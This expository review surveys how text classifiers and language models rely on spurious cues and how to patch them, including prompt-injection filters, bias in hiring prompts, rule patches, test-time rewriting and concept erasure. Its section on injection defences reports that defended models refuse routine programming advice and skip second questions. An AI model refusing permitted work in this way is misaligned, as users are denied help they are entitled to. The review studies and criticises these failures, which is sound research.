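A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would think all three filters were excellent. The transformers' errors suggest that they rely on cues similar to the linear model's, but this can't be read from their weights, and Shire and Kim present it as a hypothesis. Single words can't be the whole explanation, since DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the collected prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as to play a character or run a script, and 25% of the rest.

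The easiest patch for such a filter is to raise the probability at which it blocks a prompt. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the collected prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest flagging rate DeBERTa-v3 reached was 22.6%. In one training run, it gave 32% of all the security-related and lookalike prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold slightly would not unblock them.

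A hand-written list of keywords and patterns did even worse as a detector. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts in the two special sets.

Retraining helped only on prompts written in the same style as the new training examples. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless lookalikes to the training data, DeBERTa-v3's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written lookalikes, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. Testing only on the written lookalikes would have made the fault appear fixed.

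### False alarms in live traffic

These rates don't measure the share of all requests that a filter would block in use, because the datasets concentrate the prompts most likely to cause trouble. Most of the 872 collected prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, but Shire and Kim kept only those on relevant topics. To estimate that share, a developer would need to know how often users raise such topics, which will differ between a recipe assistant and a help desk for programmers.

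Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an injection, only 7% of the prompts flagged by DeBERTa-v3 would be attacks. A false-alarm rate of about 1.3% on the 999 harmless prompts produces 13 false alarms for at most one real attack. This calculation uses ordinary harmless prompts, so the percentage of real attacks among flagged prompts would be even lower for users who often write about security.

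It is also not always clear which prompts a filter should pass. In a sample of 200 from the two special sets, the first annotator judged three not clearly harmless. A second annotator disagreed about only one, a refusal message of uncertain status. Mislabelled prompts therefore can't explain false-alarm rates above 30%, although both annotators belonged to the project. They agreed on only 75.5% of the sample when judging which prompts were close to security topics. Whether a filter should pass a borderline prompt can depend on where the filter is used, since there is less reason to discuss how to get around a login in a bank's chatbot than in a programming assistant.

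### A narrower cue after different training

A change in training can narrow a cue without removing it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, compared chat models defended with StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ marks instructions off from other text and fine-tunes the model to follow only the marked instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models on 61 harmless technical texts, all of which contained trigger words and about half of which also contained security terms.

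| Model and defence | Refused, trigger word in a general context | Refused, trigger word in a security context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The StruQ model refused about 70% of both kinds. With SecAlign, the models accepted advice on overriding a timeout setting but refused advice on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment, a routine task for programmers. Testing only general technical text would have made SecAlign appear to have almost solved the problem.

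Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign models react to the combination of a trigger word and a security context. But they had no texts with security terms and no trigger words, so the models may be reacting to the security terms alone. They also chose the 61 texts as examples of failure, so the table doesn't show how often these models refuse technical text in general. SecAlign was not applied to the StruQ model as a repair. The two defences used different training data as well as different methods, and either could explain why SecAlign models react to a narrower cue.

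### Position and surrounding text

The position of text in the input can also be a spurious cue. Injected instructions often arrive late, for example in a web page retrieved after the user's request, so defence training can teach a model to treat any later text as suspect. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%.

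These figures count any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, including responses that stop after the first question. But when Li and colleagues put five questions in a prompt, the original Mistral kept answering, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on. The results for Llama 3 are harder to interpret because its second question went into a separate input field, and the defences train models to give text in such fields less authority. A list of trigger words could not fix the failure to answer a second question, since that question may not contain any.

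Filters that check a chat model's answers can also react to the user's prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt. The two versions form a counterfactual pair in which only the prompt changes, so a filter that classifies only the answer should give the same result for both. The unsafe prompt raised the share of answers flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for classifying prompts and answers, showed almost no change.

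### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

The same fault has been documented for longer in toxicity classifiers, which label online comments as abusive or acceptable. Their trigger words include the names of groups that people often insult. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues, who wrote the paper, measured the problem with template sentences in which only the identity term changed.

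The 2026 UNMASK experiments on online comments showed that BERT depends on religious keywords in a similar way. BERT is an old model, so this result doesn't show how strongly current moderation systems react to the same words.

Identity terms resemble the actor's name in a film review, because replacing one group with another should rarely change whether a comment is abusive. Masking these terms can still cause errors, because a classifier that has no information about who a comment is about can't distinguish "rats are vermin" from the same sentence about a religious group.

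## Rules and written instructions added after training

A developer who knows that a trained classifier relies on a spurious cue can change its input text or its output label without changing the classifier. These patches take little work to make and are easy to undo. They are often the only option for people who use a model through a company's interface and can't access its weights. But the weights that cause the fault don't change, so the classifier behaves as before on any text the patch misses.

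### Pattern rules, swaps and masks

Murty and colleagues tried pattern-matching rules on a sentiment classifier built from the transformer T5. For clothing reviews, the rules labelled a review negative if it contained a phrase like "needs to be returned" or complained about a boxy fit, and accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.0%. For Yelp reviews containing the word "star", the rules labelled a review negative if it awarded two stars or fewer, and accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.7%. One of these rules matched the favourable review "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent".

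A rule can also replace words in the input. Replacing slang such as "bomb" with plain words such as "good" raised accuracy on Yelp reviews containing slang from 89.1% to 91.9%. But accuracy fell from 100% to 88.1% on a control set that used the same words in their ordinary senses, such as in a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant.

Masking works best when the cue is irrelevant and easy to find, as a name usually is. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five large language models to score 60 Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female names, with nothing else changed. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. A filter that replaced the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. This was bound to happen because the male and female versions were then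 identical, so the result doesn't show that masking would work on résumés that reveal gender in other ways.

The mask also made GPT-4o refuse to score 42% of the résumés, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of that analysis. The placeholder labelled the missing text as a private person's name, which seems to have triggered the model's safety training. A more natural replacement, such as "the candidate", might avoid the refusals, but they didn't test one.

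Language models can now write pattern rules too. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that builds a set of rules for a task, collects the texts that the rules get wrong, and asks a language model for patch rules to correct those errors. The system keeps a patch only if it doesn't lower the F1 score on held-out texts, or if it makes the rules more precise. Without this check, the patches drifted towards patterns that fitted the failures in the prompt but didn't generalise.

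### Patches written as sentences

Pattern rules fail when a condition depends on meaning. Murty and colleagues designed their "if c, then q" sentences for such cases. In "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", the condition c is that the review describes food this way, and the consequence q is that the food is good. The system adds two components, called heads, to the original classifier and combines all three outputs in one formula:

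output = g(x,c) × I(x,q) + [1 − g(x,c)] × f(x)

Here x is the text, and f(x) is the original classifier's probability that the text is positive. The gating head outputs g(x,c), the probability that the condition c holds. The interpreter head outputs I(x,q), the probability of a positive label given the text and the consequence q.

Suppose the original classifier reads "The tacos were the bomb" and gives it a 0.2 probability of being positive. If g = 0.9 and I = 0.95, the patched output is

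0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875

so the label changes to positive. For a review in which the police find a bomb, the gate should be close to zero. With g = 0.05 and the other values unchanged, the output is 0.24, close to the original 0.2.

Some patches override the label directly, as in "If food is bad, then label is negative". These need no interpreter, because the label is written in the patch. If there are several patches, the system estimates how likely each one's condition is to hold for the input, and applies only the patch with the highest estimate.

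Both heads need training before they can handle patches. Murty and colleagues wrote templates for patches and for short labelled sentences, then filled them in automatically. The gating head learned to give a higher probability to conditions that were true of a sentence than to false ones drawn at random. The interpreter learned to predict the label from the sentence and the consequence. Training also included examples from the original task to preserve the model's performance on it.

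This training can also teach the interpreter a shortcut. If "greasy" always appears in negative sentences, the interpreter can learn the word's meaning from the labels and ignore the patch. Murty and colleagues prevented this with nonce words whose meanings changed from one example to the next. The sentence "The food at the restaurant was wug" was positive if its patch defined wug food as good, and negative if the patch defined it as bad. A planted nonce cue is useful because it has a fixed link to a label, but these words had none, so the interpreter could learn their meaning only from the patch. They also arranged the data so that "food is good" did not by itself predict the label, to keep the interpreter from simply copying its answer from the patch.

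Patches with seven different consequences produced the right label in 70.6% of cases on average with the nonce words and 55.6% without them. The nonce words raised accuracy from 56.5% to 88.7% for "food is bad", but by less than one point for "has kids with". The complete system scored higher than 70.6% on the paper's main sentiment tests, so the difference between the two versions is more informative than either figure.

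### What the sentence patches achieved

The table compares the trained system with simpler methods on the controlled tests, such as the one with the weird pizza and the weird waiter, and on the Yelp reviews with slang. The second column of figures shows the share of predictions that stayed the same, and the other three show accuracy.

| Method | Patch applies | Patch does not apply | Reviews with slang | Same words, ordinary senses |
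|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 50.0% | – | 89.1% | 100% |
| Pattern rules | 50.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patch text added to the input, no patch training | 68.7% | 63.8% | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Trained sentence patches | 100% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |

The trained system also scored 100% on sentiment tests where the patch explained an unfamiliar adjective. Simply putting the patch in front of the text often changed answers it should not have affected. T5 tended to copy the label word from the patch whether or not the condition held.

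The patches also gave developers some control over real reviews. Murty and colleagues took Yelp reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and wrote patches that based the label on one of the two. The classifier gave the intended label for 79.6% of these reviews, up from 52.1% before patching. When the patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

Murty and colleagues also tested patches on relation extraction, where the classifier had to decide from a text whether two people were married. The original classifier often failed to distinguish having a child with someone from being that person's child. Seven patches together raised its F1 from 65.5 to 72.9, but when the researchers applied them one at a time, six of the seven lowered F1, the worst to 49.4.

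The gating head caused this by giving high probabilities to false conditions. For example, given a sentence about a woman and her father, the gate might assign 0.7 to "they have a daughter together" and 0.9 to "she is his daughter". With only the first patch, the system leans towards classifying them as married, but when the second is also available, it applies that one instead and classifies them correctly. A developer who tests each patch separately would therefore reject patches that help in combination, and deleting one patch from a working set could cause another to be applied wrongly.

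Some of the improvement also came from patches that should not have applied. When patches corrected an answer, the chosen patch's condition was true in 72.3% of cases. In the rest, the classifier reached the right label for a wrong reason, which gives little reason to expect the gain to last on new text.

Murty and colleagues then measured how many labelled examples fine-tuning would need to match the patches. It needed about 100 on the Yelp reviews with "star" and on relation extraction. It needed only 16 on the reviews with slang, but there it lowered accuracy on the control set, probably because the model learned that words like "bomb" are always positive.

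This comparison favours the patches somewhat, because writing them also required labels. Murty and colleagues wrote the sentiment patches after reading 10 to 20 of the classifier's errors. At the 6.4% error rate on the "star" reviews, a developer would have to check roughly 150 to 300 reviews to find that many errors. User complaints could supply them with less effort.

The gate has to check every patch against every text, so the running time grows with the number of patches. The system can't combine two patches, and it would probably fail on kinds of patch that its templates don't cover, such as patches that require counting.

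### Why better labels are not evidence of less reliance

Most of Murty and colleagues' patches supplied knowledge that the classifier lacked, such as the slang meaning of "bomb", or overrode its answer under some condition. They did not test whether swapping a cue still changed the patched classifier's output, so their results don't show whether a sentence patch can stop a classifier from relying on an actor's name.

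The formula suggests that a patch would only partly remove the name's effect. In the toy film-review model, the name raised the probability of a positive label from 0.12 to 0.73. With the gate g at 0.9, the original classifier's output gets a weight of only 0.1, so the name's effect through that classifier falls from 0.61 to 0.061. But the interpreter also reads the whole text, including the name, and starts from the original classifier's weights, so it may rely on the name as well. When g is near zero, the patch barely applies and nearly all of the name's effect remains.

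It is also hard to write the right patch. "If the review mentions this actor, then label is negative" replaces one error with another. "If the film is described as dull, then label is negative" corrects some reviews, but the classifier still relies on the name in the rest. The natural instruction is to ignore the name. This tells the classifier how to decide rather than stating a fact about the text, and the 2022 system had no templates for such instructions.

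In informal trials in 2022, GPT-3 had the same problems as T5 when patches were placed in the prompt. Many developers now classify text by prompting a large language model, and they can add written instructions without first training the model themselves. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) uses a language-model classifier's errors on labelled data to write rules for distinguishing the labels it confuses. On three benchmarks, these rules raised macro F1, the average F1 across labels, by up to 10.0 points without fine-tuning. In a sample of the rules, 87.3% were correct and useful, but the system has no automatic check to catch the others. The results again show that added knowledge improved accuracy, but not that the classifier relied less on spurious features.

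### Telling a language model to ignore a cue

In the résumé experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues also tested one wording of an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap between female and male names fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, leaving about 85% of it, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. The gap shrank for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but grew for Llama 3.3. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two wordings on hiring decisions, and neither consistently reduced gender bias.

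Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about these instructions to the length and realism of the prompt. They averaged results over four such instructions. With short prompts, the gap between the interview rates of Black and white candidates was less than 2 percentage points for four open models. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates, with the instructions still in place.

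Other details of the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. With the added company description, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that passes a test on short texts therefore needs testing again in the full prompt the developer will use.

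Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading explanations can't replace a test on counterfactual pairs.

An instruction can also reduce a cue's average effect while disturbing individual decisions. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the answer to the same scenario with race and gender removed. The table gives the average distance between the two in the log-odds of "yes".

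| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups but moved the answers further from those given without information about race or gender. Most of the instructions also made the models more likely to say yes in general. Raising every score equally would increase this distance without making any answer depend more on race or gender, so the greater distance doesn't mean that reliance on them doubled.

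Some individual results do show a change in reliance. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. The model seems to have overcorrected for an expected bias.

The same thing happened with a different cue, the user's own side in a dispute. Christian and Mazor described 60 disputes from both sides and varied which side belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 supported a position more strongly when it was the user's, by 9.34 on the same kind of scale. When told not to favour the user, it favoured the other party by 5.94, so it still relied on the cue. Qwen's preference for the user fell from 16.10 but stayed above 11 under every instruction.

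### When naming the cue helps

The most encouraging results come from language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added invented citations to the wrong answers only, then warned the judges about this kind of bias. They also ran a similar test with professional-looking formatting instead of citations. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

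| Judge | Fake authority, no warning | Fake authority, warning | Formatting, no warning | Formatting, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The warning about authority corrected more than half of Claude's errors, but even with it Gemma chose the wrong answer in a quarter of the pairs. The warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges, which had made few such errors without it.

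Asking a judge to review its decision afterwards worked less well against fake citations than warning it beforehand. Claude often recognised that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its original choice had not been biased. It corrected 26% of its errors after the review, compared with 58% when the warning came first. Against formatting, the review worked better than the warning and raised accuracy for every judge.

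These figures show improved accuracy, but not whether the judge ignores a cue or uses it in reverse. Invented citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would score 100%. To tell the two apart, a developer would also need pairs in which the correct answer has the citations. GPT-4.1's reaction to the user's side of a dispute shows that a model can use a cue in reverse.

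*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested debiasing strategies on five judge models and found that the best strategy depended on the model. Of the 20 effects tested, five were statistically significant, and only two remained so after correction for the number of tests.

Instructions seem least effective when the cue is a style of writing and the task calls for an overall judgement. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two language models to grade answers on content alone and not to penalise grammar, informal language or style. Llama 3.3 still deducted an average of 1.90 points out of 10 from essays rewritten in informal language, and Qwen 2.5 deducted 1.20. Programming answers lost almost nothing. Jadhav and colleagues did not test the models without the instruction, so the instruction may still have reduced the penalty. Rewriting an essay in informal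 language can also weaken its argument, which would justify part of the deduction.

### Rewriting the text before classification

A developer can have another model remove or change a cue instead of asking the classifier to ignore it. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) used a language model to rewrite each test text in several ways and combined a frozen classifier's predictions on the rewritten versions. The method is meant to help with unfamiliar text in general, not to remove a particular cue.

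*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a known cue. The method produces one version of each text for every possible value of the cue, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the probabilities. If the editing is perfect, the average can't depend on the cue's original value.

Their main example is a classifier that decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. In its training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Suppose the description of someone's work alone puts the odds of "paralegal" at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If gender and the description are unrelated within each occupation, an ideal classifier trained on these data multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man. The probability of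 "paralegal" is then 0.987 for the female version of the biography and 0.174 for the male version. Averaging the two gives 0.58, whichever version the classifier was originally given.

That average ignores gender, but it is too low, since the evidence about the person's work supports 0.80. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, simple averaging still ranks texts in the best possible order, so developers have to adjust the averages only if they need accurate probabilities.

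The experiments used six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In a second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was the user's stated opinion of the solution. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. In the first column of results, the link between cue and label is reversed from training.

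| Task and method | Link reversed | No link | Link as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, no patch | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| Occupation, averaged versions | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Occupation, retrained on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| Maths, no patch | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| Maths, averaged versions | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Maths, retrained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.707 |

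After averaging, the models relied very little on the cue, since their results barely changed when its link to the label did. The retrained occupation models still did slightly better when gender agreed with the training pattern, though they were more accurate than the patched models in every column. As the last column shows, averaging lowered the occupation score from 0.988 to 0.912 and the maths score from 0.961 to 0.700 on texts like those in training, because the models could no longer use the cue.

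Removing the cue also can't give a model an ability it never learned. The models in the table were trained to predict the whole text as well as the label. When Matton and colleagues trained models to predict only the label, the ones trained on balanced data scored 0.791 on reversed maths examples, while averaging raised the biased models' score only to 0.676. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, in which a strong cue stops a model from learning harder features.

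The occupation results depend on careful editing. Claude Opus changed the names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the changes. The test included only paralegal biographies that this process could rewrite successfully, so it excluded the hardest cases. The classifier must also run on each text once for every value of the cue, which is manageable for two genders but not for thousands of actors' names. Replacing every name with the same neutral placeholder requires only one run per text.

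The model has to see the rewritten text without the original. Christian and Mazor showed models a scenario with race and gender removed, but left the full version earlier in the conversation and asked them to disregard it. This moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave when they had never seen the removed details. The average distance was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, compared with 1.34 and 3.85 with no patch. Sending only the edited scenario to a fresh copy of the model removes the information completely. When the original model then saw the copy's answer, it usually adopted it, and the average racial and gender biases were no longer significant. In the disputes, however, both models were more likely to follow the copy's answer when it favoured the user, so it is safer to use that answer directly than to let the original model review it.

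Masking every name in a résumé still leaves other evidence of the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Differences in the colleges' reputations could explain some of this preference. Masking college names too would remove information that an employer may have good reason to consider.

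Rewriting is hardest when the cue runs through the whole text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to measure whether paraphrasing removed chosen features from an AI-writing detector's input texts. On a scale where 1.0 means complete removal, paraphrases meant to remove introductory phrases changed that feature by 0.09 and the other active features by an average of 0.26. For punctuation marks, the figures were 0.01 and 0.22. If the detector's answer changed after such a paraphrase, a developer could not attribute the change to the chosen cue.

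## Edits to a trained model's internal activations

If a developer can't cleanly remove a cue from the text but has access to the model's internals, they can try to block the cue's influence while the model runs. They can switch off the attention heads that carry the cue to the output, delete a direction from the activation vectors, or turn off individual features found by a sparse autoencoder. All three edits depend on locating the cue inside the model. The model will still partly rely on the cue if an edit covers too little, and will perform worse on its task if the edit covers too much.

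### Switching off attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues edited the GPT-2 film-review classifiers that they had trained to rely on planted actors' names. To locate a name's effect, they used path patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the score, here the output for "positive" minus the output for "negative".
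2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens, and save the activations of every head and feed-forward block.
3. Run it on the first review again, but swap in one of the saved activations and let only chosen later parts of the model receive the change. If the score moves, that activation carried some of the name's effect.

They did this with 200 positive reviews that contained the name tied to criticism. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2) had the largest direct effect on the score, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. No feed-forward block had much direct effect. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended mainly on feed-forward blocks, especially the one in the first layer. That block seems to add features associated with the name to the vectors at the name's position, and the late heads then copy those features to the final position, where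 they change the label.

This route explains only part of the effect. Eshuijs and colleagues inserted a random name and patched in the planted name's activations along this route only. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when they inserted the planted name itself.

The researchers switched off the heads whose output favoured one label over the other by more than a threshold. The table shows how much each planted name changed accuracy, compared with the review's original name.

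| Planted name | Reviews | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to praise | Negative | −40.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Tied to praise | Positive | +15.2 | +7.2 |
| Tied to criticism | Positive | −19.6 | −0.8 |
| Tied to criticism | Negative | +16.2 | +1.7 |

The edit reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The edit removed nearly all of the effect of the name tied to criticism, but the name tied to praise still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

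Different attention heads may carry the influence of the two names. In one trained model, the three heads with the largest effect were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6 for the name tied to criticism, and 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2 for the name tied to praise. A developer who traces one name and switches off its heads could therefore leave the other name's influence largely intact. The heads also differ between models trained with different actors, so the developer has to repeat the tracing for each model.

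Some of the remaining effect could also come from later layers compensating for the edit. Path patching measures a head's contribution while the rest of the model works normally. When a developer switches the head off, later heads receive different vectors and may contribute more. Eshuijs and colleagues warn of this and suggest that more complex cases may need a more targeted edit. Because of this compensation, the developer can't predict the result of switching off several heads together by adding up their individual effects, and has to test the edited model as a whole.

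This edit seems best suited to strong cues. When a name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, its effect passed through a few parts of the model. At lower frequencies, the effect involved more parts, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names.

### Deleting a direction with a probe

In its simplest form, concept erasure uses a probe to find a direction for the cue, then deletes that direction from the model's activations. Concept erasure requires no tracing, but the deleted direction may also carry task information.

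The two-number film-review classifier, in which the opinion and the name agree in 90% of reviews, shows what can go wrong. After a training time of 100, it had a weight of 4.12 on the opinion and 1.08 on the name. A probe that predicts the name from the same two numbers faces the same problem with the roles reversed, so it ends up with these weights the other way round. Deleting that direction replaces the opinion entry with

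0.94 × opinion − 0.25 × name

A classifier that had used only the opinion would now depend on the name as well. Repeating the process, as this method usually requires, makes the problem worse. After the first deletion, the activations still predict the name because opinions and names match so often. A second probe would find this pattern, and deleting its direction would leave nothing.

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that more training doesn't always prevent this. The proof assumes ideal conditions, in which separate entries of the vector hold the cue and the task features, and the cue's entries alone predict the cue perfectly. It also assumes that training finds the probe with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features agree with the cue on those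 nearest examples, giving the task features some weight widens the margin, so the probe uses them. The first deletion then damages the task features or mixes the cue into them, and later deletions can't repair this. After enough rounds, the method can erase everything in the vector.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the same problem in experiments that don't rely on these assumptions. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the cue, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it. A good erasure method should leave such a clean classifier unchanged. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions and the cue was the presence of negation words. Repeated deletion reduced the clean classifier to guessing whenever the cue was at all correlated with the label in the data used to fit the probes. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

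If developers stop deleting directions as soon as task accuracy drops, the classifier can end up relying on the cue more than it did at first. Kumar and colleagues showed this with artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the cue was sentence length. When the cue and the label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round of deletion. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

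The same results undermine a common test of whether a model uses a property, which erases the property and treats any loss of accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Erasing the property also reduced the accuracy of clean classifiers, which had not used it.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids training a probe. It calculates its edit directly from the average vectors and the correlations between their entries. The 2023 paper *LEACE* proves that two conditions are equivalent:

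- The average vector is the same for texts with the cue and texts without it.
- No linear classifier can predict the cue with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, a class that includes the log loss used to train most classifiers.

Many edits satisfy these conditions. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance:

edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

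Here W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the cue, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a cue that is either present or absent, this removes at most one direction, as He and colleagues note. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of probing and deletion removed 360 and still did not erase it completely.

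Equal averages don't guarantee that the classifier stops relying on the cue, however. In the film-review example, the opinion averages 0.8 when the name is present and −0.8 when it is absent. To make these averages equal, LEACE sets the name entry to 0 and replaces the opinion entry with

opinion − 0.8 × name

Before the edit, changing the name from −1 to +1 raised the classifier's score by about 2.2 points. After the edit, the same change lowers the score by 2 × 0.8 × 4.12 = 6.6 points, so the classifier relies on the name about three times as much, in the opposite direction. It still labels all the training reviews correctly, and a new probe trained in the usual way would not detect the name.

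He and colleagues point out that the guarantee has a related gap, because a linear score can still rank texts by the cue when the averages are equal. In this example, ranking reviews by the edited opinion entry puts a review with the name above one without it 81% of the time.

The cause is the correlation in the data used to fit the eraser. If the opinion and the name were unrelated in that data, LEACE would delete only the name entry. Fitting the erasure within each label has the same effect here, because all positive reviews have the same opinion value and differ only in the name. He et al. contrast this with erasure across the whole dataset. Fitting within each label requires the developer to have task labels as well as cue labels. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, but in this two-number case it only rescales the same mixture of opinion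 and name.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, so deleting one direction usually removes a much smaller share of the task evidence. *LEACE* tested the method by erasing gender from BERT vectors of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The guarantee covers gender across the whole dataset, so gender can still be informative within a profession, and the refitted classifier may have learned to use that.

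An edit at one layer can also fail because a later layer restores the cue from parts of the model that the edit did not reach. The LEACE paper therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a property at every layer. The erasers are fitted in order, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer. The paper reports erasing part-of-speech information from several language models and measuring how well they predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and to 3.24 with an older erasure method. Deleting random directions instead left the loss at 0.69, which shows that the damage came from losing this particular information. But parts of speech are essential to language, while most spurious cues are much narrower concepts, which the paper recommends testing.

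LEACE blocks only linear prediction, while later layers of a transformer can combine entries nonlinearly. This matters less when the edit comes just before the last layer, which is linear. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that also blocks nonlinear prediction. On BERT vectors of biographies, it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, two versions of an earlier nonlinear method kept profession accuracy at only 56% and 61%. These figures don't measure whether swapping the gender in a biography changes the predicted profession.

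### Erasure on inference and toxicity data

Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE to the cues that UNMASK had found in BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives averages over three training runs. MNLI (also called MultiNLI) has the same six groups that Sagawa and colleagues used. The toxicity data have 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities.

| Test | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
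|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, accuracy | 80.1% | 62.6% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| MNLI, worst group | 62.1% | 35.2% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| HANS, accuracy | 52.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
| Toxicity, worst group | 59.0% | 65.4% | 55.7% | 64.6% |

LEACE lowered BERT's ordinary MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and almost halved its accuracy in the worst group. RoBERTa lost much less accuracy, perhaps partly because it used fewer of the cues, so LEACE had less to erase.

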